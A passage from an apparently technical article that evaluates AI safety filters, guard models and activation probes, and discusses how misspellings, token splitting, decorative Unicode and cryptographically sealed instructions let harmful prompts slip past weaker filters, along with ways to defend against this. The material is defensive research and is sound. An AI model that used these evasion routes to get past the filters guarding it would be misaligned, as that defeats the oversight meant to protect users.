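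The result for Llama Guard is weaker than it looks, because the 1B model performs close to chance in every field. Half of the texts are harmful, so a filter that flagged texts at random half the time would have a recall of 50%, a precision (the share of flagged texts that are truly harmful) of 50% and an F1 of 0.5. On texts for messaging and posting platforms such as Instagram and X, for example, the 1B model had a recall of 44.1% and an F1 of 0.467. These figures imply a precision of about 50%, which means it flagged harmful and harmless texts at almost the same rate.

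The 8B model was clearly better on the same texts, with a recall of 49.4% and an F1 of 0.612, which imply a precision of about 80% and a false-positive rate of about 12%. In other fields, such as computer code, it caught very few harmful texts, which lowered its average F1 below that of a coin flip. Average F1 therefore favors a model that flags half of everything over one that flags little but is usually right.

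Granite Guardian's two sizes also flag at different rates. On messaging and posting platforms, the 3B model caught 81.6% of harmful texts and the 5B model caught 65.5%, but their F1 scores imply false-positive rates of roughly 48% for the 3B model and 23% for the 5B model. Neither study compared its models at the same false-positive rate, so the results don't establish which size detects more when both wrongly flag the same share of harmless inputs.

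The two evaluations also disagree about ShieldGemma. Young ranked the 2B model above the 9B model, but Kang and colleagues' full results give the 9B model a higher F1 in all 12 areas they tested. They left ShieldGemma out of their size comparison because both versions did poorly. Since the ranking changes with the test set, it can't support the claim that small guard models are better in general.

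Differences between models of the same size are often larger than differences between sizes. In Young's test, the six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 38.0% to 85.3% in accuracy. In Kang and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 2 and the larger version of Llama Guard 3 both had 8 billion parameters, but the newer model's F1 was lower on computer code (0.138 versus 0.510) and higher on messaging and posting platforms (0.612 versus 0.497). An operator can infer little about a guard model from its number of parameters without knowing its training and safety policy.

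GLiGuard, a small encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, came close to the best guard model on standard test prompts in its developers' comparison. Its design and training were also different, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### An experiment on size and fragmentation

None of these studies tested the same safety prompts in clean and fragmented form on filters that differed only in size. That would require a family of models that share a tokenizer and pretraining text. The Pythia models are a possible starting point, since they cover a wide range of sizes and Howe and colleagues have already turned them into classifiers. A family of encoders would be better for drawing conclusions about encoder filters such as Prompt Guard.

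The researchers would proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune every size on the same correctly spelled prompts, and repeat this from several random starting values to measure chance variation.
2. Set each model's threshold so that it flags 1% of the same clean, harmless prompts.
3. Test each harmful prompt in its normal form, with one ordinary typo, and with the correct spelling split into unusual tokens.
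4. Test harmless prompts in the same three forms, to see whether the false-positive rate rises.
5. Record every decision separately, so that each prompt can be compared across models and forms.

Because all the models would share a tokenizer, they would receive the same fragments. Setting the threshold would require a large set of harmless prompts. With 1,000 prompts, only ten would lie above the threshold, so a few unusual ones could shift the result. With 10,000, 100 would lie above it.

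The fairest measure would use only harmful prompts that all the models catch in their normal form. If each model were tested on its own set, a small model's set might contain only the most obvious prompts, which are probably also the easiest to recognize with a typo. In the invented example above, both models caught 820 prompts. If the large one still caught 790 of these after a typo and the small one 740, they would retain 96% and 90%. The difference would reflect how they handle the typo, not which prompts they could recognize without it.

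The correctly spelled but unusually split prompts would help explain any such gap. If the larger models did better on these as well as on typos, they would probably be better at joining fragments into words. If they did better only on typos, they would more likely be better at working out which word the writer meant. Repeating the fine-tuning with some misspelled prompts would then show whether a small model can learn the same skill from more suitable examples or whether the skill requires a larger network.

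## Whether a filter can be weaker than the model it protects

Using the guarded model as its own filter would avoid most differences between the two, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the running cost. Most filters are therefore much weaker than the model they protect. This may let some harmful prompts through, because a filter can't judge a text it can't interpret, and the guarded model can interpret and act on some of those texts.

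This conclusion requires two more assumptions. The first is that some of the texts only the guarded model can interpret are harmful requests, which is plausible because people can misspell a harmful request as easily as a harmless one. The second is that the filter passes texts it can't interpret, which depends on its training and threshold.

### Where the gap comes from

The guarded model might understand more than the filter because of its tokenizer, its training or its computing power.

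An operator can often avoid a tokenizer mismatch by choosing a guard model from the same family as the model it protects. This may not help much, because most tokenizers in the TokSuite comparison did about equally well on altered text.

A developer can reduce a difference in training without enlarging the filter, for example by adding altered text to its training data, as Shire and Kim did.

A filter has to use less computing power than the model it guards if it is to stay inexpensive to run. An argument that every weak filter must fail therefore has to rest on this difference in computing power. Otherwise, it applies only to filters with an unsuitable tokenizer or too little training.

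Experiments rarely separate the effects of a classifier's computing power from those of its training. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Claude models of five sizes on the same set of about 70,000 prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The larger classifiers generally detected more such requests. But the amount of text each model was trained on before fine-tuning was proportional to its size, so computing power and training varied together.

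The same researchers retrained only the last layer of the largest model. The resulting classifier performed about as well as a fully trained one that used a quarter of the largest model's computation, although it fit held-out examples of its training data worse than fully trained models with similar test results. The researchers think the large model's existing abilities help it with unfamiliar text, while a small filter would have to learn those abilities from its own examples.

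### When the filter is the guarded model

Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts addressed to the same model. The filter and the guarded model therefore had the same tokenizer, training and computing power, but the filter still missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and flagged 14.1% of harmless questions about computer security. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0% of the attack prompts but flagged only 6.7% of the harmless questions.

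Pro presumably understands these prompts at least as well as Flash, so it seems to classify them by a different standard. Requests for help with an attack can closely resemble requests for help with legitimate security work, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of their labels are wrong.

A missed prompt therefore doesn't prove that the filter failed to understand it. Better evidence for the argument would be a prompt that the filter catches when spelled normally but misses when misspelled, while the guarded model answers both versions correctly.

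### The impossibility theorem

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that a gap in computing power can be enough to defeat a filter. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from the 1990s. A time-lock puzzle is a message that is quick to seal and that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computing. Opening it takes a long chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. Cryptographers have worked for decades on the assumption that the chain has no shortcut, though nobody has proved it.

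The theorem involves four programs:

- The ordinary prompt generator writes a wide variety of harmless prompts and stands for honest users. The filter must accept nearly all of these prompts, which rules out a filter that simply rejects everything.
- The adversarial prompt generator is about as fast, but its prompts contain a sealed harmful instruction.
- The filter may learn from real data and from the model's answers to test prompts. It can't see the model's weights, and it has much less computing time than the model.
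- The constructed model is a normal language model with an added procedure that opens a sealed instruction and follows it. On ordinary prompts it almost always behaves like the original.

If the constructed model needs a computing time of roughly $t$, the theorem applies to every filter whose time grows more slowly than $t^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For any such filter $F$,

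$$\left|\Pr[F\text{ flags an adversarial prompt}]-\Pr[F\text{ flags an ordinary prompt}]\right|\le\delta$$

where $\delta$ becomes smaller as the puzzle becomes more secure. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% would then have a recall of at most 1% plus $\delta$ on the adversarial prompts, hardly better than flagging prompts at random.

The time limit restricts which filters the theorem covers. If $\varepsilon$ were one half, giving the model 100 times as much computing time would raise the filter's limit only tenfold. A filter that always used a fiftieth of the model's time would eventually exceed that limit as the model's computing time grew, and the theorem would no longer cover it. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) accordingly describe the result as applying to filters that are "substantially cheaper" than the model.

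The formal theorem applies only when the difference in computing time between the filter and the model is very large, but some accounts draw broader conclusions. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, concludes that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that jailbreaks will always exist if safety gets fewer computing resources than capability.

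The theorem also shows only that a model with this weakness could exist, not that any existing model has it, and the 2025 paper concedes that the model it constructs may behave in a "contrived" way. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter should work for every model, including one its developer can't inspect. They add that weaknesses that seemed artificial in theory have led to real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract in 2016. This is a good reason not to trust a filter in front of an unknown model. But an operator usually has to protect one particular model, and the theorem doesn't predict how well a filter would protect it.

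The proof doesn't depend on tokenization. Ball and colleagues represent all text as zeros and ones, and their result would hold even if the filter and the model used the same tokenizer. Recognizing *libary* as *library* also doesn't require a long chain of calculations that only a large model can perform. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think a small filter can't learn to handle misspellings.

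The conference version adds an experiment in which disguised harmful prompts usually got past two real guard models more often than plain ones did. The guard models may have lacked suitable training rather than computing time, so the result only weakly supports the theorem's explanation.

### Rejecting or cleaning text the filter can't read

A filter can block text that it can't interpret. Anthropic applied this to the training data for the classifiers described above, under rules that treat teaching the model a new cipher as restricted content. The classifiers can therefore learn to block an attempt to set up a private code even if they can't decode messages written in it.

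This reply doesn't refute the theorem, because the adversarial prompts in the proof look just like ordinary ones. It works better against real attempts to disguise a prompt, which often look strange. Honest users probably rarely write in newly invented ciphers, so a filter can reject those with few false alarms. But honest users do make typing errors, and rejecting every prompt with an unfamiliar spelling would cause many false alarms.

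The filter would also have to detect when it can't interpret the text. A misspelled word sometimes breaks into tokens with a clear but unrelated meaning, such as the *elf* in a misspelling of *development*. The filter may then give a harmful prompt the same low score as a harmless one, with no sign of the error.

Another program could instead correct the text before the filter reads it. Ball and colleagues also have a theorem about this, based on watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify text as the output of a particular model. If a watermark can survive the kinds of edits the program makes, so can a hidden instruction. As before, they construct a model that looks for the instruction, so the theorem doesn't imply that correcting ordinary misspellings is useless.

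### Reading the guarded model's activations

A classifier can also read the guarded model's activations, the hidden states that the model computes anyway when it processes a prompt, so it shares the model's tokenizer. If the model's early layers have rebuilt a misspelled word, a classifier that reads a later layer may be able to use the result.

The usual tool is a linear probe. It multiplies each value in the hidden state $h_t$ at token $t$ by a learned weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

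$$s_t=\sigma(w\cdot h_t+b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ is the two-label version of the softmax. By the estimate of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

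The probe still has to combine the scores of all the tokens. A simple average works badly on long prompts. If 5 tokens in a row score 1 and the other 995 score 0, the average is only 0.005. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token:

$$a_t=\tfrac12 s_t+\tfrac12 a_{t-1}$$

The researchers took the highest value that this average reached anywhere in the prompt. After five tokens that score 1, the average reaches $1-0.5^5$, or about 0.97. This probe performed at least as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much computation as the guarded model, while the probe with a simple average did worse than even the smallest classifier. The researchers didn't test any of these classifiers against people specifically trying to defeat them.

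Kramár and colleagues compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini models instructed to act as filters. The table gives error rates for some of them. The "window probe" uses learned weights to average the scores in every stretch of ten tokens, then takes the highest average. The long prompts contained up to about a million tokens, and none of these probes was trained on text that long.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Reworded attacks missed |
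|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% |
| Simple-average probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Running-average probe | 1.0% | 13.6% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Window probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |

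The window probe missed the same share of short attacks as Flash, using less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. A filter can therefore use far less computing power than the model it guards and still classify some prompts as well, because it reuses computation the model has already done.

But the probe missed twice as many of the reworded attacks as Flash did. All three probes had access to Flash's hidden states, yet their results differed widely, so that access doesn't guarantee accurate classification. The hidden states may contain the relevant information in a form that a simple probe can't use, or the probe's training examples may not have included the patterns it needed to learn.

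Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had better results with Claude Sonnet 4. They tested a probe on about 7,000 conversations in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, close to the rate for a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

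The probe and the Haiku classifier also tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their logits worked better than using either alone. Combining two separate classifiers of different sizes helped much less.

None of these experiments compared normal and misspelled versions of the same prompts, so it is unknown whether probes are more robust to typing errors than separate filters are. Probes also require access to the model's hidden states. A company that uses someone else's model over the internet normally lacks that access and must rely on the provider to run the probe.

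### Passing doubtful prompts to a larger classifier

An operator can combine a cheap filter with an expensive one by letting the cheap filter check every prompt and pass on only the suspicious ones. The average cost per prompt is

$$C=c_1+f\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the small filter, $c_2$ that of the larger classifier, and $f$ the share of prompts that the small filter escalates. Suppose that the small filter costs 1 unit per prompt and the larger classifier 50. If the small filter escalates 5% of prompts, the average cost is $1+0.05\times50$, or 3.5 units, compared with 50 for running the larger classifier on everything.

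Escalation also allows a lower threshold. A filter that blocked 5% of harmless prompts would be unusable for most products, but escalating that 5% only delays the answers slightly. The small filter can therefore catch more harmful prompts than if it made the final decision.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested two such systems. In one, the small filter used about a third as much compute per input as the larger classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic. By the formula, the small filter accounted for $\tfrac13/(\tfrac13+0.1)$, or 77%, of the total compute, which limited the savings. In the other system, a probe replaced the small filter and used almost no compute. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a weighted average of both scores decided the outcome.

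They compared these systems with a rebuilt version of Anthropic's older filters and with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then the answer as the model writes it. The two newer systems also read both the prompt and the answer, so they are more than input filters. A "serious flaw" in the table is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

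| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that the original filters added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. If the rebuilt version added the same amount, the system with the probe would add only about 0.8%.

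Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original filters. The rebuilt version of those filters refused only 0.073%, so the fall in refusals is smaller than this comparison suggests.

The evidence on security is also weaker than the rates suggest. If the system with the probe had been only as secure as the older filters, testers would have been expected to find about 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the test questions changed between some of the trials. The results show that the system needed much less computation with the probe and had no obvious loss of security, but they don't show that the probe made it safer.

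Kramár and colleagues used a probe with two thresholds. It passes prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends only the middle group to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide and overlapped. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also found that two stages sometimes did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. They think the small filter helped by clearing many harmless prompts that the stronger classifier would have flagged by mistake.

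But a prompt that the small filter confidently passes never reaches the larger classifier. If the small filter escalates a share $e$ of harmful prompts and the larger classifier catches a share $r$ of those, the recall of the whole system is $e\times r$. With $e=90\%$ and $r=95\%$, recall is 85.5%, and even a perfect larger classifier would raise it only to 90%.

Misspellings could make this worse. If typing errors reduced the share of harmful prompts that the small filter escalates from 90% to 70%, recall would fall from 85.5% to 66.5%, even if misspellings didn't affect the larger classifier. Escalating prompts with uncertain scores would help only if the misspelled prompts had such scores. But a classifier can be confident when it is wrong, as Shire and Kim's DeBERTa filter often was.

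The small filter may do better on an easier task. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, OpenAI has used a fast classifier only to detect whether a text is about biology, followed by a stronger one to detect whether it is dangerous. A text usually contains many clues to its topic, so wrong characters should reduce accuracy less, as Tao and colleagues found with news topics.

An operator could also escalate prompts with unusually many tokens per word. That signal is too crude for blocking prompts, but escalation would only delay honest users briefly. In the example above, escalating another 3% of prompts would raise the average cost from 3.5 to 5 units.

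Random checks are a poor way to estimate how many harmful prompts the small filter passes. If a million prompts include 1,000 harmful ones and the small filter escalates 90% of these, the other 100 are among the roughly 950,000 prompts it passes. A random sample of 10,000 passed prompts would contain about one harmful prompt. An operator would learn more by running the small filter on known harmful prompts, in both normal and misspelled form, and counting how many it escalates.

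## How filters can be made less sensitive to the split

A developer can make a filter less sensitive to spelling by cleaning the text before tokenization, changing the tokenizer, or training the network on more varied input. An operator who can't retrain a filter can still clean the text or run a second classifier alongside it. Researchers have tried few of these remedies on input filters, so most of the measured gains come from translation, question answering and sentiment analysis.

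### Unicode normalization

Unicode has separate codes for many characters that readers treat as the same letter. Besides the plain *l*, it includes a bold *l*, a circled *l* and a wide *l* for use in Japanese text. A tokenizer that has an entry for *library* in plain letters usually has none for the same word in wide letters, so it splits the wide version into single characters or bytes.

NFKC, one of Unicode's standard forms of normalization, converts many of these variants to plain letters. It first looks up each character in a fixed table and replaces it with a simpler equivalent if the table lists one. It then joins letters and separate accents into single characters where Unicode has a code for the combination. The results vary with the type of change:

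| Input | After NFKC |
|---|---|
| ｌｉｂｒａｒｙ, in wide letters | library |
| *e* followed by a separate accent | é, as one character |
| 10² | 102 |
| *low* with a Cyrillic *о* | no change |
| libary | no change |

The best evidence for normalization comes from TokSuite, a comparison of 14 models that differ only in their tokenizer. On questions written in decorative Unicode characters, accuracy fell by a relative average of 0.53, but the drop was only 0.11 for the model with XGLM's tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute this to NFKC, a simple lookup-table normalization that XGLM's tokenizer applies before splitting the text. The other 13 models had drops between 0.51 and 0.61, so no other tokenizer feature made nearly as much difference. Greater model size did not help, since the 7-billion-parameter version did no better on these characters than the smallest one.

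The gain doesn't extend to other changes. With typos, scanning errors and similar noise, XGLM's drop was 0.12 in English and 0.22 in other languages, close to the averages of 0.15 and 0.21. With missing or added accents, its drop was 0.49, slightly larger than the average of 0.44. NFKC also doesn't change lookalike letters from other alphabets, because they are different letters in Unicode.

Normalization takes almost no computing time, but it discards information. Turning 10² into 102 changes the number, and Altıntaş and colleagues point out that XGLM's tokenizer can no longer represent or produce styled text faithfully. This matters less for a filter that outputs only a label. But a filter that has learned to treat decorative characters as suspicious would lose that clue. This should reduce false alarms on harmless decorated text, but it might also lower recall.

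An operator can add NFKC normalization in front of an existing filter without retraining it. If only the filter receives the normalized text, it checks a different string from the one the guarded model receives. Sending the normalized text to both avoids this, but the guarded model would then receive 102 when the user wrote 10². SentencePiece normalizes some variant characters by default, so filters with SentencePiece tokenizers, such as Prompt Guard, may already do some of this normalization.

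### Spelling correction

A simple spelling corrector looks up each word in a dictionary. If a word is missing, it lists dictionary words that are one or two edits away and picks the most likely one, based on how common each word is and how often people make that kind of error. If it corrects *libary* to *library*, the tokenizer returns the usual tokens and the filter can work as if the error had never happened.

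Tao and colleagues say that commercial products handle noisy text mainly through spelling correction and text normalization. Because character noise harms embedding models more than LLMs, they expect correction to help embedding models more, so it should also help small encoder filters more than guard models. They base this expectation on how quickly the models' scores fell under noise, which shows how much a perfect corrector could recover but not how much a real one would.

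A real corrector would recover less, particularly from heavy noise. When each character has a 10% chance of being wrong, an eight-letter word has a 19% chance of containing at least two errors, which make the correct word harder to find. Dictionary lookup also misses errors that produce another real word, such as *weak* for *week*.

A corrector can also damage correct text, because it can't easily distinguish a misspelled word from a rare one. It might change the surname *Smyth* to *Smith*, or the variable name *lst* to *last*. An English corrector would find almost no Turkish words in its dictionary, and might replace some of them with similar English words.

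Whether spelling correction helps overall depends on the text. Suppose a corrector repairs 80% of typos and wrongly changes 30% of the correct words missing from its dictionary. In 10,000 words of email with 200 typos and 100 unusual names, it repairs 160 words and damages 30. In 10,000 words of program code with 20 typos and 2,000 unusual variable names, it repairs 16 and damages 600.

Operators can limit the damage from spelling correction by identifying the language first and skipping code and capitalized names, though typos in the skipped text then remain. They can also score both the original and the corrected prompt and use the higher score. This preserves whatever the filter detected in the original, but it doubles the filter's computation and produces more false positives. If each version has a false-positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is between 1% and 2%, so the operator may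 have to raise the threshold and lose some of the recall gained.

### Changing the tokenizer

Meta modified the tokenizer of both Prompt Guard 2 filters to resist attacks that fragment tokens or insert spaces. The model card gives this purpose but doesn't explain how the new tokenizer works. An entirely new vocabulary wouldn't match the base encoder's embedding table, so Meta probably changed how the tokenizer prepares or splits the text.

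Meta's published results don't isolate the effect of this change, because the filters it compares differ in several other ways. To measure the tokenizer's contribution, Meta would have to train the same filter with the old and the new tokenizer and test both versions on normal and misspelled prompts.

The only independent evidence is Shire and Kim's finding that Prompt Guard 2 caught a slightly smaller share of attacks with altered characters than of ordinary ones. That isn't encouraging, but the two sets of attacks differed too much for the result to show that the modified tokenizer failed.

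### Characters and bytes instead of subwords

A more radical change is to use single characters or bytes as tokens, so that a typo can't break up a longer token. CANINE, which processes characters, kept more of its score under character noise than comparable subword encoders. ByT5, which processes bytes, had the smallest drop of the 14 TokSuite models on English spelling errors. On typos, scanning errors and similar noise, its drop was 0.14 in English, close to the average of 0.15, and 0.18 in other languages, which tied for the smallest. On decorative characters, its drop of 0.53 was only average. A bold *l* and a plain *l* consist of different bytes, so a byte-level model still has to learn that they mean the same thing.

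The main drawback is the longer token sequence. At the rates given earlier, an English prompt of 100 words becomes 440 tokens with ByT5 and 115 with mBERT. A standard transformer's feed-forward layers would therefore do almost four times as much computation on the ByT5 sequence, and attention, which compares every token with every other, would make about 15 times as many comparisons. CANINE avoids some of this extra computation by shortening the sequence inside the network.

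Byte-level models need a much smaller embedding table. At 768 values per entry, ByT5's 259-entry table would have about 200,000 parameters, while the 250,000-entry table in the base encoder of the larger Prompt Guard 2 model has 192 million. A developer could use the saved memory for more transformer layers, but extra layers, unlike a larger table, would slow the filter.

A byte-level network may well need more layers than a subword one, which could be a problem for a small filter with few layers. Altıntaş and colleagues cite an earlier comparison which found that ByT5 needed more layers to represent the structure of words than mT5, its subword counterpart with the same architecture and data.

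A developer also can't convert an existing subword encoder to bytes just by replacing its tokenizer, because the network would need training on byte input. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest looking for a compromise between the efficiency of subwords and the robustness of bytes, and name subword regularization as a candidate.

### Random segmentation during training

Subword regularization means training a network on randomly varied segmentations of the same text. A network that receives *library* sometimes as one token and sometimes as several has a chance to learn that the different sequences mean the same thing. Kudo introduced the method for translation. For a filter, the aim would be to find the parameters $\theta$ that maximize

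$$\sum_{(X,y)}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(x\mid X)}\left[\log P(y\mid x;\theta)\right]$$

where $X$ is a training prompt, $y$ its correct label and $x$ a randomly chosen segmentation of the prompt. In words, the filter should give the correct label a high probability on average over the possible segmentations.

A prompt has too many segmentations to calculate this average exactly. Instead, the training program draws one at random each time it uses the prompt, so the network sees different segmentations of the same prompt. After training, the tokenizer produces the canonical segmentation as usual, and the filter runs as fast as before.

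The method of drawing a segmentation depends on the tokenizer. With Unigram, every segmentation already has a probability. Kudo takes the $l$ most probable segmentations and draws one with probability

$$\frac{P(x_i)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{l}P(x_j)^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ controls how much the segmentations vary. In the earlier example, *un* + *kind* had a probability of $8\times10^{-4}$ and *unk* + *ind* one of $10^{-5}$. With $l=2$, they come up this often:

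| $\alpha$ | *un* + *kind* | *unk* + *ind* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.1 | 60.8% | 39.2% |

At $\alpha=1$ the network would almost always receive the canonical segmentation, while at 0.1 it would often receive the alternative. Kudo used 0.1 when sampling from the 64 best segmentations of each sentence, and 0.2 or 0.5 when sampling from all possible segmentations. The program can sample from all of them without listing them. It works through the sentence as the Viterbi algorithm does, but at each point it adds up the probabilities of the options instead of keeping only the best one. It then draws the tokens one by one from the end of the sentence to the beginning.

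### BPE-dropout applied to one word

BPE has no probabilities for its segmentations, so Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, introduced randomness into the merging process. Their program keeps the vocabulary and the order of merges but sometimes skips a merge:

1. Split the word into single characters.
2. List all the learned merges that could apply to the current tokens.
3. Remove each merge from the list with probability $p$.
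4. If any merges remain, apply the one that BPE learned first and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

The probability of skipping a merge, $p$, is usually 0.1 during training. Afterwards it is always 0, which gives normal BPE. At $p=1$ the program would skip every merge and return single characters.

With the five merges learned earlier from the four-word text, normal BPE splits *lowest* into *low* and *est·*. One run of BPE-dropout might go like this:

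| Current tokens | Possible merges | Skipped | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| l o w e s t · | e + s, l + o | none | e + s |
| l o w es t · | es + t, l + o | l + o | es + t |
| l o w est · | est + ·, l + o | none | est + · |
| l o w est· | l + o | none | l + o |
| lo w est· | lo + w | lo + w | none |

The list is now empty, so the result is *lo* + *w* + *est·*. Skipping *l* + *o* in the second row made no difference, because *es* + *t* had priority and *l* + *o* was available again in the next round.

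With $p=0.1$, the exact probabilities are as follows:

| Segmentation of *lowest·* | Probability |
|---|---|
| low + est· | 80.3% |
| lo + w + est· | 8.5% |
| l + o + w + est· | 7.3% |
| The nine others together | 3.9% |

BPE-dropout can produce all 12 possible segmentations of *lowest*. But with $p=0.1$, it leaves *e*, *s* and *t* as separate tokens, as they are in the misspelling *lowset*, in only about 1.2% of draws. Training on correctly spelled text therefore gives the network few examples of these tokens as parts of *lowest*, and none with the letters in the wrong order.

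A larger $p$ would produce more of these fragments, but training text split mostly into single characters doesn't resemble the normal segmentations the network receives later. In tests with English and French, Provilkov and colleagues got the best translations at $p=0.1$, while models trained with high values couldn't translate at all.

WordPiece needs a third method because it splits words by longest match and doesn't keep a list of merges. *MaxMatch-Dropout* (Hiraoka, 2022) makes the tokenizer randomly ignore vocabulary entries during its search. If the vocabulary contains *word*, *or*, *rd* and the single letters, WordPiece normally returns *word* as one token. If it ignores that entry, it returns *w*, *or* and *d* instead.

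### What random segmentation gains

Provilkov and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. BPE-dropout scored at least 0.5 points higher than normal BPE in 11 of their 12 tests, with a largest gain of 2.3 points. It also scored higher than Kudo's method in eight tests. The gain shrank with more training text. When the program varied only the English side of English-French training data, BLEU rose by 1.0 with 250,000 sentence pairs and by 0.5 with 16 million.

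With noisy source text, BPE-dropout improved translations by up to 2 BLEU points even when the training set was large. This matters for filters because it suggests that training on unusual splits of correctly spelled words also helps a model handle text that contains errors. The evidence is from translation systems, though, and a gain in BLEU can't be converted into a gain in a filter's recall.

Random segmentation helped most with small training sets, and filters tend to be fine-tuned on small sets. With large amounts of data, randomly segmenting only the model's input worked better than also randomly segmenting its output. This suits a filter that outputs only a label, since it has no output text to segment. At $p=0.1$, training sequences were about 1.25 times as long as normal, so the extra compute is modest.

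Hiraoka tested classification by fine-tuning BERT models that others had trained with normal WordPiece, as a filter's developer would. Fine-tuning with random segmentation raised F1 from 77.28 to 78.55 on predicting a product's genre from its reviews, and from 70.99 to 71.68 on predicting its rating. On short film reviews, accuracy rose only from 90.97% to 91.07%, well within the range of chance. These tests used ordinary text, so they suggest that the method doesn't harm accuracy on clean prompts but don't measure its effect on misspelled ones.

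### Robustness to random splits

In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested robustness more directly. They fine-tuned a Llama model with about one billion parameters on 10,000 multiple-choice questions about the letters in words, such as how many times a letter occurs, using ten random segmentations of each question. They then compared the model's accuracy on canonical and randomly chosen segmentations of the test questions.

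They tried three ways of creating the random segmentations:

- StochasTok picks a token at random, replaces it with two smaller tokens that spell the same string, and repeats this until it has made the required number of splits.
- StochasTok-Uni first decides how many splits each token gets, then chooses with equal probability among all the ways to split it that often.
- Uniform-K chooses with equal probability among all segmentations of the whole text at a given distance from the canonical one, including those whose tokens cross the original token boundaries.

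StochasTok can't produce every segmentation. To split *revolution* into *re*, *vol* and *ution*, it would first have to split off either *revol* or *volution*, and neither is in the researchers' example vocabulary. The other two methods can produce this split.

The table shows the results with light variation, about one extra split per ten tokens. The figures for random segmentations are calculated from the published losses.

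| Segmentations in fine-tuning | Accuracy, canonical | Accuracy, random | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 94.0% | 64.2% | 29.8 |
| StochasTok | 94.8% | 83.1% | 11.7 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 94.8% | 86.0% | 8.8 |
| Uniform-K | 93.8% | 89.0% | 4.8 |

Even light variation removed 61% to 84% of the loss and barely changed accuracy on normal input. Using more splits in training removed nearly all of the loss. Under the most harmful segmentation found for each question, accuracy fell to 6.1% for the model with canonical fine-tuning and to 69.6% for the one with Uniform-K, so training on random splits is less effective against worst cases than against random ones.

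Steger and colleagues also trained a model with 50 million parameters from scratch. Random segmentation made the model only slightly more robust when used in the original training, but helped much more when added in fine-tuning. A developer who starts from an existing encoder may therefore get most of the benefit without repeating the original training.

Guard models offer another option because they can learn from examples in their prompt. The researchers gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved questions before each test question. When the examples had canonical segmentations, randomly segmenting the test question reduced accuracy from 83.9% to 70.3%. When StochasTok had split the examples, the same change reduced accuracy from 87.7% to 81.8%. The benefit was smaller on more general questions, and the examples make every prompt longer.

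A theoretical argument for a simplified one-layer transformer also gives an upper limit on how far the output can move when up to $k$ tokens change. This limit grows with $\sqrt{k}$, so quadrupling the number of changed tokens would at most double it. But the formula applies to any model of this type, however it was trained, so it doesn't by itself explain why random segmentation helps.

These experiments change the tokens but not the spelling, so the large gains don't show how much better the model would handle misspelled words. The questions are also about the letters in words, and practice with smaller tokens may help more with answering them than with recognizing a harmful request.

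### Training on misspelled text

A developer can also put misspellings in the training data. This gives the network the fragments that real errors produce, including letters in the wrong order, which random segmentation never produces.

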